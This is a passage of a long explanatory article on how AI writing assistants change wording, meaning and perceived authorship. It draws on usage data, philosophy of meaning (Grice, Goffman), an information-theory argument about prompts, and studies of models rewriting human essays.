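# Do AI writing assistants change what people say and who is taken to have said it?

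## What writing assistants do and what is disputed about them

An AI writing assistant is software that suggests, corrects, rewrites or drafts text for a person who will send it as their own. Some assistants are built into other programs, such as the email feature that shows suggested words in grey ahead of the cursor. Others are general chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which people can ask to improve a paragraph they paste in. Most newer assistants run on a language model, a system that is trained to predict text and produces a word or part of a word at a time.

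*AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines its subject as communication between people in which an AI system acts for one of them by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to help that person achieve the message's purpose. This definition is broad enough to include a writing assistant that corrects a verb ending and one that writes a condolence letter the sender never reads.

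### From spelling correction to full drafts

In an invented example, Sam emails a colleague, Dana, to propose a meeting on Tuesday about a budget. Dana types back: "cant do Tuesday, mabye Thursday, not sure about the budget yet". The table shows her note after each of six kinds of help, ordered by how much of the message the software determines. The results are also invented, and show what each kind of help can do but does not always do.

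| Kind of help | What Sam receives | What Dana did not supply |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction | cant do Tuesday, maybe Thursday, not sure about the budget yet | Two letters in the right order |
| Rule-based grammar checking | Can't do Tuesday, maybe Thursday, not sure about the budget yet. | An apostrophe, a capital and a full stop |
| Autocomplete | Can't do Tuesday, maybe Thursday, not sure about the budget yet, but I'll have numbers for you by then. | A promise with a deadline |
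| Polishing | I can't make Tuesday, but Thursday should work. I'm still finalising the budget. | A firmer yes to Thursday, and the news that the budget is nearly done |
| Expansion | Hi Sam, Thanks for your message. Unfortunately I have another commitment on Tuesday, but I'd be happy to meet on Thursday. I'm still reviewing the budget and will send you an update before then. Best, Dana | Thanks, an excuse, some warmth, a task under way and a promise |
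| Full drafting, from the instruction "reply to Sam" | Hi Sam, Tuesday works for me. I've looked over the budget and it seems fine. See you then, Dana | Everything except the addressee |

A simple spelling corrector compares each word with a list. It corrects "mabye" but misses "cant" typed for "can't", because "cant" is also an English word, meaning hypocritical talk. A grammar checker can catch this error because it looks at neighbouring words. Neither program adds anything that Sam could hold Dana to.

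Autocomplete can add a few words of new content, which Dana has to press a key to accept. Accepting a suggested promise is still different from thinking of one. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people as they watched replays of their own sessions with an autocomplete tool, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions typically appeared after a two-second pause, often before the writers had worked out what they thought. The writers turned from forming their own ideas to judging the ones on the screen, but still felt in full control. The researchers had set the tool to favour one side of an argument about social media, so the study shows how suggestions can influence writers more clearly than it measures how much an ordinary email program does.

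Polishing means asking a model to improve the wording of a finished text without changing what it says. Expansion means asking it to turn notes or a short instruction into a longer text. In practice the two overlap. Dana's polished message is hardly longer than her note, but it changes "maybe" to "should work" and presents an open doubt as a job in its last stages. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study of undergraduates, includes the prompt "make this longer with better words", followed by a single line about monthly meetings and plans for library programs. That student wanted both polish and length, so the model had to add to what the student had written.

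Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, sort uses of AI in writing by where the content comes from. At one end of their spectrum, people use AI only to brainstorm or outline. The next category is alteration, in which the model changes the form of a human draft. Further along, the model adds an idea the author never had, and at the far end it writes a whole post from minimal input. This classification works better than counting words, and legislators draw a similar line when they exempt ordinary editing from labelling duties. But someone must still decide whether replacing "maybe" with "should work" changes the form or the content.

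### Why a model changes words nobody asked about

A rule-based checker works on one place in the text at a time. In LanguageTool, a widely used checker, each rule has a pattern that describes an error, and the program flags text that matches it. The example in its rule editor is "bed" followed by "English", where the writer probably meant "bad English". According to the LanguageTool developer guide, a rule also has a message and a suggested replacement in its source file. Text that matches no pattern stays unchanged, so the program misses any mistake for which nobody has written a pattern.

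A language model, by contrast, usually writes the passage again. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, describe such a model as a function that takes a string of words and returns a probability for each word that could follow. Given Dana's note and the instruction "fix this", the model computes those probabilities, and the software picks a word or part of a word, adds it to the string, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Dana's words reappear only where the model gives them a high enough probability. It often does, since a corrected sentence mostly resembles the original, but no step in the procedure keeps a phrase because Dana chose it.

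Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then train it further to produce responses that people or other programs grade as good. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) attributes over-editing to both stages. According to the paper, prediction favours likely wording and training on instructions adds flexibility, so the edited text tends to be smoother than the task requires.

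The size of the problem depends a good deal on the instruction. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, distinguish minimal-edit correction, which repairs errors and leaves the phrasing alone, from fluency correction, which may restructure a sentence to make it sound native. They told seven models to fix all grammatical and spelling errors in sentences from learners' essays and to copy any sentence that had none. The models caught many errors but also swapped synonyms and rephrased correct clauses. Precision, the share of a model's edits that match the reference corrections, was often below 45%.

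On the final test, the precision of Google's Gemini 3.1-Pro rose from about 53% to 82% when the researchers gave it 15 sentences at a time and a prompt that listed what to fix and what to leave. But in the earlier round, telling the models to make minimal edits and not to paraphrase reduced the share of real errors they corrected by 6 to 22 points. These scores overstate the harm in one respect, because a harmless synonym lowers them as much as a damaging one. They probably understate how often harm occurs in ordinary use, since few people give a chatbot detailed instructions before asking it to edit an email.

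Chance also affects which edits a model makes. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) describes a method that collects several corrections of the same sentence from one model and keeps only the edits that recur in a set number of them. The reasoning is that an edit that appears in one run but not the next is due more to random variation than to any error in the sentence.

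Changes to a text are harder to notice in a chat window than in a spelling or grammar checker. A checker underlines a word, and the writer accepts or rejects the fix. A chatbot, as *Beyond the Chat* (2023) pointed out, typically replies with a fully revised draft, and the author has to compare the two versions mentally. Software can mark the differences, but when most of the words have changed, an important change is hard to find among all the marks.

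### How many people use them, and for what

More than 1 billion people were using ChatGPT in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). It is harder to say how many of them use it to write, because the published breakdowns count messages, not people. For the most detailed breakdown, which is a year older, Chatterji and colleagues ran automated classifiers over a sample of about 1.1 million conversations on consumer accounts. They found that writing made up 24% of all messages in July 2025 and about 40% of work-related ones. At the time, 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week, so about four billion of those messages were for writing. Writing's share had fallen from 36% a year earlier, but total traffic had grown more than fivefold, so the number of writing messages had more than tripled. In OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to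 September 2026, writing is still more common at work than outside it.

About two-thirds of the writing messages in the 2025 study asked ChatGPT to modify text that the user supplied, and one-third asked for something new. This split does not show that most users edit their own prose, as people often claim, because the two-thirds include translation and "argument or summary generation", and users can paste in text that someone else wrote. According to the newsletter Forklightning, writing made up 28.1% of all messages over the whole year, editing or critiquing supplied text 10.6%, and translation 4.5%. Personal writing and communication, such as emails, made up another 8%, according to the technology site TechSpot. So editing in the strict sense was about two-fifths of writing requests, and drafting personal messages was a little under three-tenths.

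Office use leans further towards editing. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 175,274 prompts sent in one week of February 2026 to the chat version of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Almost a quarter asked for edits to a text. Refining existing content was more common than generating new content in all twenty occupational groups, by 38% to 11% among property managers and by 17% to 7% among software staff. Between June and September 2025, refining rose from under 22% of prompts to 28.5%, while generation stayed flat. The data exclude help that people request directly inside a document or an email, which is some of the most routine assistance.

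People seem to rarely ask chatbots for the lightest kind of help, such as a spelling or grammar check. In the first study of *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), a writing experiment, these checks made up 3% of participants' requests, compared with 38% for edits such as condensing or restructuring and 30% for full stories. A request for an edit is also weak evidence of how much of the final wording is the writer's. In *NIRVANA* (2026), a dataset of students writing essays with ChatGPT, some students wrote their own text, asked for a rewrite and pasted the result over what they had written. Counting prompts would classify these students as using ChatGPT for editing, even though hardly any of their own sentences may have survived.

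### Three separate questions

People who argue about writing assistants tend to run three questions together.

*Does the text keep the intended meaning?* The intended meaning is what the writer wants the reader to understand, including how strongly the writer makes each claim. Dana's note, "Not sure about the budget yet", could mean that she has not read the budget, or that she has read it and has doubts. Changing it to "I'm still finalising the budget" gives it one meaning, possibly the wrong one. Researchers have found shifts like this when models rewrite human texts. Only Dana can say for certain what she meant, and she may not have decided.

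*Whom does the reader take the author to be?* This question is about what Sam believes. He may assume that Dana chose the words, and he may also assume that she stands behind them. He can be wrong about the first and right about the second.

*Can anyone establish who wrote it?* Answering this requires evidence, such as earlier drafts, a chat history, a record of edits, or statistical traces in the finished text. Sam's impression may be accurate but impossible to prove.

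The answers can differ from one another even for Dana's small email. Suppose she reads the expanded version closely before sending it, and she does have another commitment on Tuesday and is willing to send an update. Then she accepts what the message says, Sam is wrong only about who phrased it, and anyone she lets see her chat history can check what the assistant contributed. If she sends the full draft unread, she has the same kind of record, but Sam now believes she has approved a budget she has not settled. If she sends her own note with only "mabye" corrected, Sam is right about what she means and who phrased it, but she may be unable to prove that to someone who accuses her of using a chatbot, because a person who types straight into an email keeps no drafts.

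Joos and colleagues took six LinkedIn posts from before 2020, had two models alter them under four different prompts, and showed 214 people the results, unlabelled and mixed with the originals. One prompt told the model to insert an idea that was not in the post, so those versions departed from the author's meaning by design. Readers rated them about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, for both trustworthiness and transparency, than versions produced by the simple request "Refine this post", but not reliably higher than the originals. When asked directly about authorship, readers recognised the versions with the added idea as AI-altered 49% of the time, and altered posts in general 43% of the time. The researchers knew exactly which posts a model had altered because they had kept the originals and the prompts.

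## Arguments about meaning and authorship

Dana can send Sam a sentence she did not write, and Sam can hold her to it. Whether she meant it is a separate question, and the usual ways of thinking about it predate by decades software that can draft an email.

### What it takes to mean something

The best known of these tools is the British philosopher Paul Grice's distinction between two uses of the word "mean", which he drew in *Meaning* (1957). If certain spots mean measles, the patient has measles. But three rings on a bus bell can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken and it isn't. Grice called this second kind non-natural meaning. Remarks have it, and so do some gestures and drawings.

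He then asked what a person has to do to mean something in this way. Causing a belief is not enough. If a man leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect B, he has planted evidence but has not told the detective anything. Letting the audience see the purpose is not enough either. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants this, but the head would convince her whatever she thought of his intentions.

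Grice compared a photograph with a drawing to work out what it takes to mean something. Someone shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being overly familiar with Mrs X. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he had found it by accident. A drawing of the same scene would do so only if he took it as an attempt to inform him, rather than as a doodle. So the person who made the drawing meant something by it, but the person who showed the photograph did not. Grice concluded that to mean something by an utterance is roughly to intend it to produce an effect in an audience "by means of the recognition of this intention".

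This definition does not require the speaker to compose the words. A person who signs a birthday card can mean the printed verse. Likewise, Dana means "I can't make Tuesday" even if a model phrased it, as long as she has read the sentence and wants Sam to believe it on her word. If she sends a full draft unread, and it contains a line saying that the budget "seems fine", she has no intention about what Sam should believe about the budget, so on Grice's account she did not mean that sentence.

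Sam has every reason to think that she did. Grice noted that we take people to intend what their words normally convey unless we have a good reason to think otherwise. If a sender doesn't read a draft before sending it, the reader can therefore form a reasonable but false belief about what the sender meant.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model cannot mean the sentences it produces, and that its words have no literal meaning at all. They reason that speakers' intentions settle which of several possible meanings a word has on a given occasion, and that models have no such intentions. In one of their examples, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she believes an animal is stuck there, though everyone else can see that the object is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would say that her statement is false,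 so her intention must determine what "bat" meant.

In another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's cases, Sita passes on a remark about a bat without knowing which kind the first speaker had in mind, so what she reports depends on that speaker's intention. If they are right, a model as the first speaker would have no such intention. A landlord might paste a chatbot's sentence about "consideration" into a letter without knowing whether it refers to thoughtfulness or to the payment that makes a contract binding. On their view, nobody would have meant one rather than the other.

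*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) defends the opposite conclusion, that chatbots' output has meaning, though it describes Grice's approach as the one philosophers generally take. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) suggests a middle position, in which intentions are one source of meaning and models' words have another. A name, for example, may owe part of its meaning to the way a community has used it. The dispute matters mainly for sentences the sender skipped or did not understand, because a person who reads, understands and sends a sentence supplies an intention.

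### Animator, author and principal

Grice wrote as if one person did everything that speaking involves. In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) distinguished three roles. The animator physically produces the utterance, the author selects the sentiments and the words, and the principal is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to them.

In ordinary conversation one person fills all three roles, but Goffman listed many exceptions. A clerk who reads a deposition aloud is only its animator. An interpreter at a conference voices an official's speech. The official is committed to its content, although someone else may have written it.

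Defenders of AI writing often compare the software to an office secretary. Poveda, in an opinion piece of February 2026, describes an executive who dictates a memo. His secretary drafts it, organises it, polishes the language and sends it out under his name, and nobody claims that she wrote it. The comparison fits well when the software polishes a person's text. But Goffman's definition of the author combines choosing the sentiments with choosing the words, and here the executive chose the sentiments while the secretary chose many of the words. Writing assistants routinely divide the work in this way. When Dana asks only for "reply to Sam", however, the software chooses both the sentiments and the words.

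Stuff's *If using ChatGPT is cheating, what about ghostwriting?* (2026) defines ghostwriting as a paid arrangement in which one person writes under another's name. The term dates from about 1908, and people have been uneasy about the practice ever since. Roth argues in *Cheap Words, Expensive Judgment* that the problem is concealment. Even if a ghostwriter works from a forty-page outline that contains every argument and example, it is still ghostwriting, because readers credit the named author with work that someone else did. An editor can write a sentence that appears in print without becoming the author, because the author decides what stays.

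Roth's test depends on what readers expect. Most people assume that a president has speechwriters, so a president who uses one conceals very little. Until recently, at least, few people expected a colleague to have had help with a three-line email. Ghostwriters were expensive, which kept them to speeches, memoirs and the like, and readers had time to learn where to expect them. Chatbots cost so little that people can use them even for birthday greetings.

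A human ghostwriter can also answer for the words in ways that a model cannot. Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024) argue in *Authorship and ChatGPT* that ChatGPT is not an author because it cannot assert or promise anything and lacks knowledge, belief and intention. A speechwriter has all of these capacities, and can explain what a line was supposed to mean, refuse to write a false one, or talk the client out of it. Pro Rhetoric's *A speechwriter is not a tool* describes the job as helping leaders say what they should, and mocks an advertisement in which a user praises a writing app for filling in what he is thinking.

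If the model cannot be responsible for the text, someone else has to be. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* presents a dilemma about chatbots that talk to people directly: either they do not really speak, or we need a broader notion of responsibility. The dilemma mostly does not arise for writing assistants, because a person sends the message. Paterson (2019), who studied how groups make statements, argues that the speaker is whoever has certain responsibilities for the utterance, even if they lack the matching intention. On that view, Dana is the speaker of the draft she never read. Although she did not mean what it says about the budget, Sam is right to come to her when it turns out to be wrong.

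*I, Robot?* (2025) summarises experiments by Draxler and colleagues in which people often did not feel that they owned AI-generated text but still declared themselves its authors. *AnchoredAI* (2025) reports that participants in a follow-up were more willing to credit a human ghostwriter than an AI one. They may have felt that only a person can be cheated of credit.

### The case for publishing the prompt

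Some readers object less to concealed AI use than to how little of the text comes from the person who signed it. This complaint is usually known by the title of a 2025 essay by the computer scientist Clayton Ramsey, *I'd rather read the prompt*. Hidde's *The human input is more interesting* quotes Ramsey's view that AI output "has less substance than the prompt". Ramsey also argues that creative work exists to share experience, so a person with no experience to share has no reason to produce it.

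Panickssery's *Just Posting Some Prompts* quotes two writers who give the same advice for other reasons. Jacob Falkovich grants that models write well enough when told exactly what to say, to whom and why, but asks why only the model should get those instructions. Byrne Hobart wants to see the prompt so that he can have ChatGPT write the essay around his own interests.

Ramsey's complaint is that expansion adds words but nothing the writer meant. Information theory, the mathematics of signals and uncertainty, gives this an exact form. Suppose Dana's message has to settle three matters:

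- whether Thursday is firm or tentative
- whether she has read the budget
- whether Sam should go ahead without her or wait

If each is equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, she has eight equally likely intentions. Sam's uncertainty about her actual intention W, written H(W), is 3 bits, because it takes three evenly balanced yes-or-no questions to pick out one possibility in eight.

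Dana's prompt, P, is "tell Sam Thursday's tentative and I haven't read the budget". Two of the eight intentions fit it, one in which Sam should go ahead and one in which he should wait. Someone who has read the prompt is still uncertain by 1 bit, written H(W|P). The mutual information between W and P is the average amount by which learning P reduces uncertainty about W:

I(W;P) = H(W) − H(W|P) = 3 − 1 = 2 bits

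The model then expands the prompt into a 120-word email, T. Ramsey's argument needs one premise, that the text depends on the writer's intention only through the prompt. In other words, once the prompt is fixed, every possible email is just as likely whichever of the remaining intentions Dana has. It follows that

I(W;T) ≤ I(W;P)

This result is called the data processing inequality. The information that the prompt and the text together give about W can be added up in either order, so I(W;P) + I(W;T|P) = I(W;T) + I(W;P|T). The term I(W;T|P) is what the text adds for someone who already has the prompt, which is zero by the premise. The term I(W;P|T) is what the prompt adds for someone who already has the text, which cannot be negative. So the text carries at most as much information about W as the prompt.

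So the email can convey no more than 2 bits about what Dana wants, however long it is. If the model writes "Thursday should work" whether she called the day firm or tentative, the email conveys only 1 bit.

The assistant can also add something Dana never said, which is worse than padding. Suppose it ends the email with "please go ahead without me", which is what she wants in half of such cases. Sam does not know how she produced the email, so he thinks he has learned all three things, even when the last is false. If he had read the prompt, he would have known to ask.

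### Where the premise fails

The inequality is a theorem, so any weakness in the argument lies in its premise or in the conclusions people draw from it. The premise fails when the writer chooses among outputs. If Dana asks for two drafts, one telling Sam to go ahead and one telling him to wait, and sends the one she agrees with, her choice supplies the missing bit and the email carries all 3 bits. Picking one of *n* drafts can add up to log₂ *n* bits, and typing a correction can add more. Sam sees the same 120 words either way, so he can't tell from them whether Dana chose that draft or sent the first one that appeared.

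The premise also fails when the model has information about the writer from outside the prompt, such as old emails, a calendar or earlier chats. If Dana's past messages let a model get the third matter right nine times in ten, even an unread email conveys about 2.5 bits. The bound then applies to the prompt and the other information together.

The model already contains some of that information for well-known writers. In *Can AI Replace Me Already?*, the commentator Richard Hanania reports giving Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 about 500 words of his unpublished analysis of the *Iliad*, a subject he had never published on. The model named him as the author. This is good evidence that a model can hold information about a writer's style, but weaker evidence that it can supply his opinions. Hanania also had models write rival versions of two of his articles, but he told them which arguments to make.

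A text can also be worth reading for reasons unrelated to what its author meant. One of Panickssery's published prompts asks for a comparison of criminal law in eleven Western countries, with tables and court cases. Someone who wants to know about bail in Denmark may learn a good deal from the resulting report but will learn nothing from the prompt. The inequality limits how much a reader can learn about W from T, but not how much they can learn about Danish law.

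Finally, the inequality concerns what could be recovered by an ideal reader, who knows exactly how the writer's words relate to her intentions. Translation is the clearest case where a real reader differs. If Dana writes her prompt in Portuguese and Sam reads only English, the English email carries no more information about her intention than the prompt did, but it is the only version he can use. The same applies, to a lesser degree, to shorthand, jargon and notes that assume a conversation the reader missed. The prompt "thu? bdgt nr" works if the model has the context, but it is useless to Sam. Falkovich's careful user, who has spelled out the whole argument, has probably written something others can follow.

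Hobart's plan has a different problem. If every reader generates a personal version of an essay, nobody has agreed to any of the versions, and a reader who finds a bad argument in one cannot tell whether to blame the writer.

### Is agreeing with a text enough?

If writers can restore their meaning to a text by selecting and correcting, perhaps authorship requires nothing more. In *I care less whether you wrote it*, Mastykarz takes this position on writing meant to convey a thought. He describes someone who explains an idea to a model, argues with it, rejects some of its points, finds holes in their own reasoning and ends with prose that expresses what they think. Mastykarz doubts that it matters who typed it and proposes asking instead, "is this what you think?" According to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *If It's Good Writing, So What if They Used AI?* (2026), the writer Abi Awomosu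 similarly holds that what counts is whether the author's own perspective and critical thinking shaped the core of the work.

Grice's definition and the greeting card example both support this view. Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* rejects it, at least for scholarship. The essay argues that signing a chatbot's text feels fraudulent even when the text accurately expresses your own ideas, because academic readers presume that the author formed the sentences. This argument depends on what scholars take a signature on a paper to mean, so it would lose its force if they came to expect something else.

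A more serious difficulty is that the writer may have had no definite intention to begin with. The prompt argument and the endorsement view both assume that an intention exists first and that the words then express it well or badly. Ben Roy, quoted in Elezea's *No One Else Can Speak the Words on Your Lips*, denies this. He describes real writing as a process of discovery that starts from half-baked ideas, and concludes that nobody can prompt a good essay into existence. *Why you should almost never use AI to write anything* cites the programmer and essayist Paul Graham, who estimates that half the ideas in an essay come to him while he is writing it.

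Dana may only form a view on whether Sam should wait when she has to write the sentence that tells him. If a model writes it for her, she no longer has that occasion to decide. She can still reject the sentence, but she is then reacting to a proposal, and experiments have found that writers tend to take on ideas a model suggests. If she accepts it, she would sincerely agree with an idea that came from the model.

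Roy's reasons don't fully support his conclusion. They show that someone who prompts an essay misses the discoveries they would have made by writing it, and a reader might not notice the loss. But Mastykarz's user finds the holes in his reasoning by arguing with a model, so people can also discover things without composing sentences alone. Even supporters of Roy's view limit it. Elezea recommends models for general business writing, and *Why you should almost never use AI to write anything* says that models good enough to take over the writing will probably exist one day. The view is most convincing where the point is to work out an opinion, as in a student's essay. In the Cairo Review's *Hybrid Writing*, a writing teacher who accepts AI tools still has students work unaided at a sentence "until it begins to mean what you meant".

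People disagree about which uses of AI replace a writer's thinking, and so about which uses are acceptable. In March 2026 the *Washington Post* columnist Megan McArdle said that she used AI to do research, transcribe interviews, suggest trims and raise objections to her argument. Hanania (2026), in *Let Bad Writers Use AI to Compose Text*, reports that critics accused her of outsourcing her thinking, though she had not said that AI composed her columns. One of them, Matthew Cole, compared her to students who admit to using AI only for brainstorming, outlining and editing, which he called "most of what writing is".

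### Does it matter to the reader?

Hanania goes further than McArdle and sees nothing inherently wrong with AI composing the text, provided the writer says so. Quillette's *Show Us the Prompts* quotes him as saying "It shouldn't really matter" if a brilliant young writer's every word turned out to be machine-generated. He makes a possible exception for memoirs.

In Marginal Revolution's *You will learn to love AI writing* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen points out that Paul Simon's "American Tune" takes a core melody from Bach, who had taken it from a 1601 love song by Hans Leo Hassler. Few listeners mind this, and Cowen predicts, without making a moral claim, that people will one day feel the same about text written with AI. He also expects that much of the time they will not know AI was used.

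Hanania bases the duty to disclose on what publishers and readers might find relevant. If Cowen is right, that condition may no longer hold, and writers would owe less of an explanation to a public that no longer cared.

But Cowen's analogy leaves out the distinction that Grice's photograph and drawing illustrate. A melody, like the photograph, has its effect wherever it came from, and so, largely, does a proof that readers can check for themselves. A promise, a condolence or an eyewitness report is like the drawing, because it works only if the reader believes a person is behind it. Hanania's exception for memoirs fits this distinction, and the question is how many other kinds of writing belong with memoirs.

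Opinion essays fall in between. The *Quillette* writer has enjoyed poems and jokes that he knew were AI-generated, but when he discovers that an essay meant to persuade him was machine-written, he resents it and loses interest at once. He has practical grounds for suspicion, since his university's rector had a chatbot write her inaugural address, and three of its four quotations were invented. Readers rarely check quotations, so even an argument they seem able to check for themselves depends partly on trust in whoever presented it.

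Others think the loss goes beyond reliability. Cohen, in the newsletter *Humane Ingenuity*, argues that the real problem with AI text is the lack of "a fellow mind behind the prose", and that better style will not fix this. He notes that the novelist who publishes as Elena Ferrante hides her identity, but her readers never doubt that there is a real mind behind her books. Cohen concedes that his argument may not apply to perfunctory writing, which probably includes most messages about meetings and budgets.

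### Who gains from the help

Hanania's title suggests another defence of AI writing, that it lets people who have something to say but write badly join public debate. Second-language writers are one example. The *Quillette* writer objects to machine-written essays but, as a non-native English speaker, is grateful for Claude's proofreading. Forum rules that ban even AI-edited text burden people like him most.

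The prompt argument is also weakest for people who need help with a language, because readers may be unable to follow their original text or may judge it by its grammar. But the writers who need the most help are the least likely to notice when a model has changed "maybe" to "should".

The stakes are higher for some disabled people. *I, Robot?* is a first-person study of an AI-powered communication aid, a device that produces speech or text for someone who cannot rely on their own voice. The device's model was trained on the user's past messages. Someone who has to select words slowly on such a device may write a three-word prompt while having much more in mind. The model then uses what it learned from past messages to supply some of what the prompt leaves out, which is the case the inequality does not cover.

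Fluent output may replace the user's own message, and the user may have little time to correct it while someone is waiting for a reply. *I, Robot?* cites ethical analyses that warn that language models in these devices can blur authorship and remove the chance for two people to build a message together.

### Credit and blame

The person who publishes a text receives the praise or complaints, whoever counts as its author. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, argue that AI changes the balance between credit and blame, because a person can deserve blame for a bad result just by being reckless or negligent, but deserves credit for a good one only through effort, talent or sacrifice. Someone who generates a report in a minute and publishes it unchecked can therefore be fully to blame for its errors while earning little credit for its merits.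 They warn of "achievement gaps", in which work turns out well but nobody can claim it as an accomplishment.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues later tested whether the public agrees. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), they asked 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore about a fictional blogger, Robin, who wrote a post with a standard language model, with one trained further on Robin's earlier writing, or without AI. In every version, Robin skimmed the post and put it online. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation, and participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved from 0 to 100.

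Participants gave Robin less credit for writing with the standard model than for writing unaided, by about 19 points in the UK, 25 in the US and 12 in China. (A programming error spoiled the unaided condition in Singapore.) But blame was about the same with or without AI in the US and China, and British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points *more* for using either model. One American participant wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

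These results support the asymmetry, with some limits. Participants gave more blame than credit even when Robin used no AI, so AI does not cause the gap itself, and the researchers caution against comparing the two scales directly. The stronger evidence is that AI lowered credit but left blame unchanged or raised it. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) infers from the asymmetry that heavier use of AI increases potential blame, which goes beyond the original argument and matches only the British data.

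The study also suggests one response to the worry about achievement gaps. When the model had been trained on Robin's own writing, Robin received almost as much credit as for unaided work in all three countries where a comparison was made. Participants explained that the output drew on Robin's earlier work. However, Chinese participants did not clearly distinguish the two models.

Another reply is that the asymmetry between credit and blame applies only to careless use. Robin skimmed, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues limit their claim to text that took little skill or effort. Their claim therefore tells us little about Mastykarz's user, who argued with the model until the text expressed what he thought. The pattern also occurs without AI. An executive who signs a memo containing a wrong figure takes the blame for it but gets no credit for the secretary's prose.

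*What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) accepts the asymmetry and raises the concern that users will bear full responsibility but get only a share of the credit. It proposes tying authorship to answerability, so that the author is the person who can defend the work, respond to challenges, and revise or retract it. This is close to Goffman's principal, the person committed to a text, but adds the requirement that this person can defend it. Dana is committed to the draft she sent unread, but if Sam asks why she thinks the budget is fine, she has no reasons to give him.

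*Owning what one did not make*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, predicts that users who feel they made few of the creative decisions in a text will feel less answerable for it. The prediction still needs testing, and the paper adds that a weak sense of ownership does not excuse a publisher from checking the output.

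## Tests in which models rewrite human texts

To find out how a model changes a text, researchers can ask it to rewrite something a person wrote without AI and then compare the two versions. Because the writer takes no part, these tests show which changes an assistant suggests but not which ones people accept. They are a good guide to what happens when people send a draft unread, and a poorer one when people correct it first.

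### Eighty-six essays about self-driving cars

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had language models rewrite student essays from 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Each of 86 university students had drafted an argument for or against self-driving cars, as if for a local newspaper. An expert had commented on each draft, on points ranging from word choice to the quality of the evidence, and the student had then revised it.

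The researchers gave the same drafts to OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, with and without the expert's comments. They could then set each model's revision beside the one the author had made. They used five instructions, based on how people in their trial had used a chatbot:

| Label in the paper | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|
| General | "Revise the essay." |
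| Minimal | "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." |
| Grammar | "Revise this essay for grammar." |
| Completion | "The text is only the first paragraph. Finish the rest of the essay." |
| Expansion | "Expand on the ideas in the following draft with more detail and depth." |

The label "minimal" is misleading. The instruction "Rewrite this essay" gives a model no reason to leave sound sentences alone, although Abdulhai and colleagues describe this condition as making only necessary corrections.

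To measure changes in vocabulary, they used Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word occurs in two texts and ignores word order. For each text, take every word's share of the total word count. Call the shares in the draft P and the shares in the revision Q, and let M be the average of the two. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w) log₂[P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂[Q(w)/M(w)]

where each sum runs over the words w in that text. The result is 0 if the two texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no word in common.

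Suppose a draft reads "benefits outweigh drawbacks" and the revision reads "benefits outweigh costs". Each word has a share of 1/3 in its own text. "Benefits" and "outweigh" also have a share of 1/3 in the average of the two texts, so they add nothing, because log₂ 1 = 0. "Drawbacks" has a share of 1/3 in the draft but only 1/6 in the average, so it adds ½ × 1/3 × log₂ 2 = 1/6. "Costs" adds another 1/6 from the revision. The total is 1/3, the same as the share of words that changed.

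If a revision changes "benefits outweigh drawbacks" to "drawbacks outweigh benefits", the divergence is 0 because both versions have the same three words in the same proportions. The measure gives a harmless synonym a score of 1/3 but does not detect a complete reversal of the argument.

When the students revised their own essays, most scores fell between 0.2 and 0.3. With the general instruction and the expert's comments, Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions scored above 0.7. With the "minimal" instruction and the comments, the averages were 0.570 for Haiku, 0.576 for Gemini and 0.616 for GPT-5 mini. So Haiku replaced more of the vocabulary when it had the supposedly minimal instruction than when it had the general one. (Some programs report the square root of the divergence, known as the Jensen-Shannon distance, and the paper's plots use both words. It is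 therefore safer to compare these scores with one another than with the worked case.)

The models also changed the mix of parts of speech in the essays. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%, but under the "minimal" instruction the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. Abdulhai and colleagues interpret the loss of pronouns as a shift from first-person argument to impersonal, academic prose.

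### How far the essays moved

The researchers measured changes in meaning using embeddings. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a separate model computes from a text. Developers train that model to produce similar lists for texts with similar content. The numbers can be treated as coordinates, so each essay is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and revising the essay moves the point.

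The students' revisions moved their essays a short distance on the plot, in many different directions. The models' revisions moved the essays further, mostly in one direction, into an area that contained no student-written essays.

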